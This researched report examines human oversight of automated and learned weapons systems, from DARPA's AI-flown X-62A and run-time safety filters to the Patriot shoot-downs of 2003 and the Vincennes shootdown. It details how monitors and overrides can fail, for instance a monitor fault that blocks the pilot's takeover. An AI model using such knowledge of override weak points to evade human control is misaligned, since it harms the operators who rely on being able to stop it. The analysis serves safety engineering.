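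A count of zero takeovers also depends on how much the pilots trust the agent, because pilots who trust it too much will take over less often and make the record look better. DARPA therefore measured trust. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI.

The flights also do not show how well the override works in a dogfight, because nobody had to use it there. Kohler and DARPA do not report how often the jet's own limits turned an agent off, so the public record does not show how much of the safety came from the agents rather than the software around them.

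The safety pilots' main job was to supervise. In the arrangement DARPA has in mind, the pilot would also be managing a wider battle and would have less attention for supervising. Kendall has also said that ACE's success contributed to the decision to go ahead with the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A drone has no one in the cockpit to press the switch, so a person's override would have to reach it over a communications link.

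### Who controls the aircraft when a monitor surrounds a neural network

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test named Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board. The analysis describes in unusual detail how a learned controller, a safety envelope and an override could work together on the same jet, though it does not cover the ACE software.

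Their method, systems theoretic process analysis, starts with a diagram of every controller and every signal between them. For each signal, the analysts ask what could happen if it is wrong or missing, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. They then write a requirement to prevent each dangerous case. The method can find possible accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact unsafely.

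In the Have Leash design, a command reaches the aircraft in four steps:

1. The neural network works out the pitch, roll, speed and yaw it wants and sends them to a run-time filter.
2. The filter passes the command on if it keeps the wingman inside the permitted airspace and safely away from the lead. Otherwise it substitutes the closest safe command.
3. A control selector receives the filter's command and the safety pilot's own command at the same time, and sends one of them to the aircraft.
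4. A separate envelope monitor tells the selector which one to use. It chooses the pilot if the aircraft breaks a flight limit or if the pilot asks for control.

The safety pilot or the engineer can turn the filter off or change its settings, for instance to enter a new airspace boundary during the flight. The neural network cannot, because it sends the filter only its desired command. The design lists no signal for turning the envelope monitor off, so the people on board can remove the protection against collisions and airspace violations but not the limits on how the aircraft flies. A battle manager could likewise have some limits that an operator may relax and others that nobody can change during an engagement.

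Staff at the ground station, the lead pilot and the wingman's safety pilot can each stop the test, and the safety pilot has the final say on flight safety.

#### An override that passes through the monitor

The pilot's request for control reaches the selector through the envelope monitor. A fault in the monitor could therefore block both the automatic switch and the pilot's request, a common-cause failure. The selector would then keep sending the network's commands to the aircraft, and the pilot would have no control even when moving the stick.

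Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to tell the pilot about any fault in itself and hand over control. They also require the selector to default to the pilot if it fails or if the filter stops sending output.

That remedy works only for faults the system can detect. A monitor that froze while still signaling normal operation would not trigger the default. A separate wire from the pilot's switch to the selector would protect against this, but it would add another part that could fail.

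Sensor data are another shared weakness, because the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the pilot all receive the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. If the lead's reported position is wrong, the network may steer too close, and the filter will check the command against the same wrong position. Hobbs and colleagues require checks that each reading is plausible, but the main independent check is the pilot's view out of the window. An air-defence operator usually has no such view of a distant track and has to rely on the screen.

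#### Other unsafe interactions

Some of the other cases come from timing, displays or the way people use the system.

| What goes wrong | Why it matters | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone turns the filter off, then on again after the aircraft has crossed a limit | The filter may have no safe command to give | Warn the crew before they turn it back on |
| The filter takes too long to calculate | The correction arrives too late to prevent a collision | Require an answer within a fixed part of each computing cycle |
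| The filter and the selector use different units | The aircraft flies at the wrong speed | Use the same units and data format throughout |
| The filter steers through the turbulent air behind the lead | The wingman may lose control, and the filter cannot detect the danger | Have the safety pilot watch for it |
| The monitor displays the wrong status | The pilot may not know that it is time to fly | Correct the error or follow a contingency plan |
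| A noisy sensor reading appears to cross a limit | The monitor ends a safe test | Train the network, and design the filter, to stay inside the limits despite noise |
| The pilot takes over too early | The test ends for no reason | Brief the pilot on the limits before every test |

The mismatch in units could be serious. If the filter commanded 500 feet per second and the selector treated the number as knots, the selector would command about 844 feet per second, and the aircraft would be unsafe even though the filter's calculation was correct.

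The noisy reading is a form of nuisance intervention, and it shows how the layers limit one another. The filter has to work everywhere inside the envelope monitor's limits, and those limits have to leave the pilot room to recover. If the filter lets the aircraft fly right up to the monitor's limits, the monitor will often end the test, but acting much earlier gives the network less freedom to do its job. Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how large the buffer between the filter's and monitor's limits should be, or what rates of missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable.

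They also make the problem easier than it would be in a war. Have Leash takes place in daylight and good weather. The lead flies planned manoeuvres, no other traffic is close except perhaps a camera plane, and nobody interferes with the aircraft. Even so, the tables of unsafe interactions run to many pages, and the paper describes them as work in progress. An analysis like this shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is. The list would be far longer for a battle manager with dozens of weapons and sensors and an enemy trying to mislead it.

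The next problem is persuading a certifying authority. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) apply structured safety arguments to a neural controller with a run-time filter, using the US military's airworthiness criteria. They say a neural network can be difficult or impossible to certify under those criteria because it is complex and may keep learning in service.

### Testing the monitor with a bad network

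A test barely exercises the safety layer if the agent behaves well throughout. Engineers can exercise it more by pairing it with a network they know is faulty.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins that used a collision-avoidance neural network from Boeing. A test aircraft receives the position of an intruder, a second aircraft on a conflicting path. The network proposes a plan to avoid it, and a conventional backup planner proposes another. A monitor predicts the intruder's path and the path the test aircraft would follow under each plan, then selects one of the plans for the aircraft to fly. The scenarios included encounters from different angles, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network.

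Cofer's monitor is a closer parallel to battle management than the X-62A flights are, because it compares whole plans before the aircraft carries one out. A monitor for a learned planner could likewise compare the planner's weapon assignments with those from a simple set of rules. But Cofer's monitor only has to predict where an intruder is going, not how an enemy will react.

The slides omit the number of encounters flown and their outcomes, so they are better evidence for the design than for its reliability. The team had already tried a similar arrangement on the ground, with Boeing software that steers a taxiing aircraft. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes the safety layer used there, which followed the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard and used several different kinds of monitor. According to Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme that supported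 the work, the monitors intervened and kept the system safe when the learned component had a simulated defect.

Cofer's team also analysed the Boeing network with Marabou, a tool that checks mathematically whether any input within a given range can make a network break a stated rule. When the two aircraft were flying in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But when an intruder was approaching and had reached the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. A flight test would reveal this flaw only if it included such an encounter.

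*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) may describe the network that has the flaw. Osipychev works at Boeing and co-wrote the Marabou study with Cofer, but neither account confirms that the network is the same. The Boeing method simplifies the separation of two aircraft to a two-dimensional problem, and makes it more conservative than the real one so that the aircraft can carry out the solution.

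Cofer argues that engineers need such mathematical checks because a common measure of software testing, how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, fails for neural networks. Tests can easily reach 100 percent on a neural network without revealing anything about unintended behaviour. The alternatives work best on small networks with a few numerical inputs, each with a known range. Cofer expects large networks that interpret images to remain hard to verify. The same would probably be true of a battle manager that takes in many tracks of uncertain identity, which makes the limits outside it more important.

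### Later flights and projects

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that ACE's learned agents were still flying combat manoeuvres that year, after the first dogfights. In September 2024 the X-62A also carried the barrier-function filter that Singletary and colleagues built. The filter can in principle supervise an AI agent, but in these flights it supervised a human pilot, so the tests did not combine it with ACE's learned agents.

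The pilot acted as a badly behaved agent. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across a geofence, an invisible boundary in the air, and the safety filter kept the jet flying parallel to it. In another test, which combined the geofence with an altitude floor, the pilot overrode the filter and took back control, which ended the run. This is a rare public example of a safety filter and a human override in the same flight, although the pilot had also given the commands that the filter was correcting.

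Singletary and colleagues report two side effects that would matter more with a learned agent that kept reaching its limits. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. The filter also began to act further from the altitude floor than necessary. Giving the filter more authority near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

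The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. A filter protects against the dangers its designers have listed, and flight tests can reveal others.

The Swedish aircraft maker Saab flew a learned agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter in 2025. The agent comes from the German company Helsing, which trained it by reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Centaur fights beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles and the timing of a shot matters more than tight turns. It flew three times over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June. Breaking Defense reports that on the third flight it faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with live sensor data. Airframer reports that the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions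 in that flight, and that a safety pilot stood by throughout. GovConExec adds that they tested how Centaur coped without some essential data.

Accounts differ on how much Centaur did. Saab (2025) states that the jet gave Centaur control and that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur issued fire commands. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two flights took place in a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. If Saab's account, the most direct of the three, is right, the pilot was on the loop for the flying and in the loop for the weapons. Designers of a battle manager could divide control the same way, letting software move aircraft and sensors by itself while a person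 approves each shot.

Janes reports that Saab plans more tests. The United States and Japan have a joint project, SAMURAI, to develop run-time assurance for AI-enabled drones that could work with next-generation fighters. A short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force describes the project's aims but reports no tests.

The air-combat trials did not test the hardest part of air defence, which is working out whether an unknown aircraft is hostile. Neither the agents nor the pilots supervising them had to do this, because the F-16 over California and the Gripen D over the Baltic both played the enemy.

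## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, its software twice reported an enemy missile where there was only a friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries shot both aircraft down, killing three airmen. In another incident, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was targeting it. The war tested whether operators could stop an automated battle manager that had misidentified its target, though this one followed rules that engineers had written and was not a learned planner.

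A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van with a crew of two. According to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student project at MIT, a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. A battalion command post normally coordinates several batteries.

### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

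In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", and the software fires unless the operator halts the engagement. In either mode, the operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

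The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not work through each step of such an engagement in time. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble, but the Army kept using it.

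In both wars, crews engaged ballistic missiles in what *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". To veto a shot, an operator had to notice the track, doubt its label, find evidence against the label and halt the engagement before launch. The mode gave operators few points at which to influence the software's decision short of stopping it.

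Patriot crews had little time to verify a track before firing. Bertuccelli estimates 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the officer to verify the track, and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles left roughly 90 seconds for all three steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. On those figures, detection and launch preparation would have left the officer at most 50 seconds to check what the software had reported.

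### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. They sent the track an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

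The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower.

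Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains the difference. The Ministry's figure is probably the better guide to the total time available, because it comes from an RAF board that had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

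The crew could have saved the Tornado by waiting, since the board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew believed it was a missile aimed at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. The Ministry describes the launch as the crew's decision, which suggests that requiring human approval would not have prevented it.

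A limit on shooting at aircraft would not have helped either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in this war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Patriot's safety envelope therefore already excluded most shots at aircraft, but to apply that limit the crew had to rely on the label on their screen, which was wrong.

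Other safeguards that might have exposed the mistake had also failed:

- The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

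A power failure might have disabled both IFF modes, but the RAF board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It also thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

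### The F-16, 24 March

On 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an F-16. The pilot believed it was an enemy missile system, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, and fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt. Some accounts date the incident to 25 March, but Fox News reported that Central Command announced it that day and said it had happened the day before.

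The crew may not have seen anything on their screens. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had left the system on automatic so that they could take cover, and the radar had misidentified the jet as hostile. If so, no one in the van was supervising the system or could have halted an engagement. The pilot intervened by attacking the radar.

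Public accounts do not give the time between the radar lock and the pilot's shot, or explain why a battery on automatic had not already fired. The case is therefore weaker evidence about Patriot's engagement software than the two shoot-downs, but it shows that misidentification can endanger the battery as well as the aircraft. An F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* complained that Patriots were locking on to friendly jets "on a regular basis" and was pleased that one fewer radar could do so.

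### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Some units put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. Hawley's description of the modes implies four combinations:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
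| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator halts it |

Keeping the launchers on standby let people hold fire without losing the speed of automatic mode. But if the software had already decided to engage a track, the order to ready the launchers also released the shot, so anyone giving that order had to remember which mode each battery was in.

The measure did nothing about false tracks, which crews had been seeing since before the invasion. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with a Patriot battalion, watched operators in Kuwait focus on what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs (2004) also reports in *Blue On Blue* that Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

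A battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the war, but the Army did not pass the battery's experience on to the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas, 2003), confirms that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about such anomalies. It adds that soldiers knew little about the settings that determined how the software behaved in combat.

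### The F/A-18, 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a bombing mission near Karbala. One Patriot battery reported the jet to the battalion command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post marked it as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

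Riggs's sources say the screens at the second battery, Echo, showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The track did not look like any false track the crew had seen. Intelligence briefings had also predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

The Washington Post reports that the command post then ordered two missiles launched. But in Hawley's account, the tactical director, who ran the air battle from the command post, said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher engaged at once. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot. Riggs also describes an order to ready the launchers followed by an automatic launch, which makes Hawley's version more convincing than the Post's.

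The standby measure failed because the override depended on an order whose effect the officer giving it did not understand. The person whose action released the missiles had not decided to fire.

#### What the crew could still have done

Patriot operators could open a page of data showing a track's speed, which might have shown whether it was a missile or an aircraft. Riggs reports that the missiles launched before anyone at Echo could check it. Accounts differ on what the radar was tracking. Central Command said operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked on to the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the speed on the screen may not have been the jet's, so checking it might not have revealed the error.

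Agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it looked. They used the same kind of radar and software amid the same electronic clutter, so the same fault could have affected both. Interference among the force's electronic equipment may have contributed to the shoot-down, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the Army's history of the campaign.

After launch, the only option left was to abort the missiles in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, a recommendation Hawley calls hindsight bias. Central Command decided against any discipline. White saw the missiles and turned, but they followed. Navy officials told his father that it was probably over within four seconds.

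#### A battery that held fire

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's software changed the label on a second F/A-18, flown by White's flight leader, from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Alpha had more time than Echo and did not fire. Riggs's sources say the battery's officers waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch.

The next day Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. The battery's officers had authority to shoot, but they held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believe those tracks were friendly aircraft too.

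These cases show that operators could override Patriot when they had time or a reason for doubt. Echo's restraint was also risky, however, because a crew that disbelieves every missile track will let a real missile through. The evidence is less solid than an official reconstruction would be, because Riggs relied on unnamed sources and none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

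### Two mistakes in 11 engagements

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine of Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) of friendly aircraft. CBS News counts 12, three of them involving friendly aircraft, but it includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.

Eleven is the number of engagements, each of which can involve several missile launches. *Air Defense* (2003), on the military website StrategyPage, puts the number of launches at 22, an average of two per engagement, but gives no source. Central Command had not announced a total when it spoke to Arms Control Today for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* in April 2003. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that there were also more than 11 volleys.

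The 18 percent figure is high largely because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 percent. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the two shoot-downs amount to one in about 20,500 flights. Patriot would have needed a rate of about one in 450,000 flights to keep friendly aircraft below 1 percent of its engagements in that war. Even if software rarely misidentifies aircraft, friendly aircraft can make up a large share of its targets when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

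Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of similar engagements, the long-run share of friendly aircraft could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its classified report in January 2005. The task force found that the encrypted form of IFF, Mode IV, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. The Army's lessons-learned briefing, which Government Executive obtained, reported that too many queries had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier tests.

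The Board recommended fixing IFF and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would not depend on a working transponder, but they protect pilots only if their planners coordinate with the missile crews. The Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning to its base, but that procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Communications were also poor. Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships lacked the links and the software to match tracks from different sensors, although commanders tended to assume that they all shared one picture of the sky. A battery could be "very much alone", and some had a weak connection to their own battalion.

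The Board also criticised how crews operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

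The Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the Board considered the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army claims all nine as successes in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

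Patriot's earlier record is a reason to treat such counts with caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Army first claimed 45 Scud intercepts in 1991 and later cut the number to 24. The 2003 count is more credible because the Board used other sensors, but it does not include every missile. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and the Arms Control Association found no official explanation for why Patriot had not engaged nine of them. Software may have classified at least three of those nine as harmless.

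Patriot's successes are as relevant to the choice of engagement mode as its mistakes. Crews made the successful intercepts in automatic mode, against missiles that left little time for a person to approve each shot. The Board expected future wars to require defence against aircraft and missiles at the same time, which would make both speed and careful identification more important.

### Hawley's argument about training

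Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the causes went back decades. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but these findings did not reach training or procedures. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it often put inexperienced people in key positions.

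Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew has a veto but lacks the knowledge to recognise when to use it, so the software effectively decides what to shoot, even though the system has a human on the loop on paper. Hawley says the military had often accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as satisfying a rule that required "positive human control".

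There is good evidence that poor training contributed to the shoot-downs. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills", and the RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. But the RAF board also described the crew as fully trained by the standards of the time. It also listed the broken transponder, the missing communications and the classification criteria as causes, and better training would not have fixed any of these.

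Alpha Battery's officers had presumably come through the same training system, yet they overrode the software and held fire when they had more time, which suggests that time can matter as much as expertise. Nobody has compared expert and ordinary crews facing these same tracks, so the public evidence does not show how much time and expertise each mattered. Hawley doubts that even a well-trained person can reliably supervise a complex automated system. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a large missile attack, because people approving each shot could not keep up.

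### Changes after the war

The quickest change after the F/A-18 incident was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. The Air Force, which controlled air-defence operations, barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot crews fired no more missiles during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so it is unknown how many threats the rule would have made them miss. The rule still applied to Patriot shots in 2017.

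The Army later replaced the improvised standby measure with a control called Weapon Safe. It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This would prevent an order to ready the launchers from accidentally firing a missile, the mistake behind the F/A-18 launch. But operators could still approve an engagement against a false track they believed was real. Echo's crew might well have consented, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did choose to fire.

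The Army also added satellite radio to battalion command posts and improved the software that classifies tracks. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the system's labels. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert.

A 2006 test of PDB-6, a major software update meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, gives some evidence of how well the early changes worked. The test also tried out a larger fire coordination centre, which would take over the decision to shoot from the two soldiers in the van. Hawley's team evaluated the human side of the test and found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

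The crews had not reached the required standard before the test began, so the result is weak evidence of how well the new software or the coordination centre would work with experts. It is better evidence that technical changes did not remove the need for expertise. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the updated system than the Army's standard provided. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reached a similar conclusion about a later Patriot test.

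Hawley's team also tried replacing drills with repeated, demanding practice led by expert instructors for soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures. The Army made the extra training equipment available but did not adopt the teaching method. No public study has measured how often crews misidentify aircraft with and without Weapon Safe or the new training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operational tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when operators met unscripted situations they had not trained for.

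## Aegis warships and two mistaken engagements

Aegis is the system US Navy cruisers and destroyers use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. It connects a long-range radar to computers that display the tracks and control the weapons. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In 2024 the crew of another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, used it to shoot down an American fighter. In the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, software had mislabelled friendly aircraft, but on the Vincennes the people who approved the shot were wrong about the most important facts even though the software had them right.

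### Rules, modes and holds

An Aegis captain can decide many of the ship's responses before a fight. The crew enters rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, for responding to tracks based on features such as speed, altitude, position or identity. Depending on the settings, the software can recommend a shot, prepare one for a person to approve, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

The Navy publishes little about the rules its ships use. The section on the Vincennes's combat-system doctrine is blank in the public copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But the investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, report that one of the ship's two close-range guns was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so the mode and the hold were separate controls, like Patriot's engagement mode and launcher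 standby.

Launching the ship's long-range missiles required several human actions. An air-defence officer gave the order to engage, and the missile supervisor asked for confirmation, received it and pressed a "firing authorize" button. The captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key, and he could have held fire by not turning it.

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared with Iran's air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable the warship's crew had. Its route took it towards the ship.

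The USS Vincennes's radar detected Iran Air Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator then added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement.

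Rogers had told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When the aircraft reached that distance, he waited, partly because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Then an operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. The crew fired two missiles when it was about 10 nautical miles away.

The ship's computers had recorded the radar and transponder data, and Navy analysts compared them with the crew's accounts.

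| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported | Investigators' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a civilian code, 6760 | A military code, 1100 | The supervisor's equipment was still querying the area around the airfield, where a military aircraft may have replied |
| Height | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet | Stress, or an operator confusing range with height |
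| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots | None specific to speed |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | A turn off the route into an attack position | Airliners the crew had seen usually flew along the centre line |

The recorded values are findings of fact, while the explanations are mostly the investigators' opinions. For example, they think at least one operator remembered 7,800 feet because the falling airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

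A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain the reports of a descent. An operator who was already sure that an F-14 was attacking may have unconsciously changed the data to fit. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who passed on the false reports without checking it. The large screen Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time.

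### Why extra approvals did not catch the error

Rogers's headquarters agreed to the engagement, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. But the headquarters had no usable live data link to the Vincennes, so it could not check the ship's reports. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation, which established that the order was genuine but not what the aircraft was. These extra approvals all depended on the crew's mistaken identification.

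Rogers also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the captain objects. While he concentrated on the gunboats, this practice made him more dependent on the adviser's spoken summaries. He was thus in the loop for each missile launch, but closer to being on the loop for identifying the target.

The crew's other tests could not reliably tell an airliner from a fighter. They repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio but did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency during the climb. The crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which did not react. They should have expected this from an airliner, because airliners normally have no equipment to detect such radar.

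Sailors on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, recalled identifying the track as a regular flight for pilgrims. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because of its path relative to the Sides. The published timeline does not show either judgment reaching Rogers. A second crew that saw the same aircraft differently could have been a useful check, but only if somebody had passed on its doubts.

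The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if the computer's data had been the ship's only source of tactical information. They still considered his decision to fire prudent, given what he had heard and how little time he had. He had known about the possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The timing fits Crist's view, since Rogers had held fire at 20 nautical miles and decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. But the aircraft was also approaching, so the timing does not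 prove that the report caused the decision.

The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Better displays would address the adviser's failure to check the altitude, but they would do less about a wrong label that an operator had typed in.

A safety envelope that relied on the "F-14" label would also have allowed the shot, but one that read the recorded altitude and transponder code directly would at least have had correct data. This is an inference from the tapes, as the investigators did not consider such a design.

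### The Gettysburg and its missing identification signals

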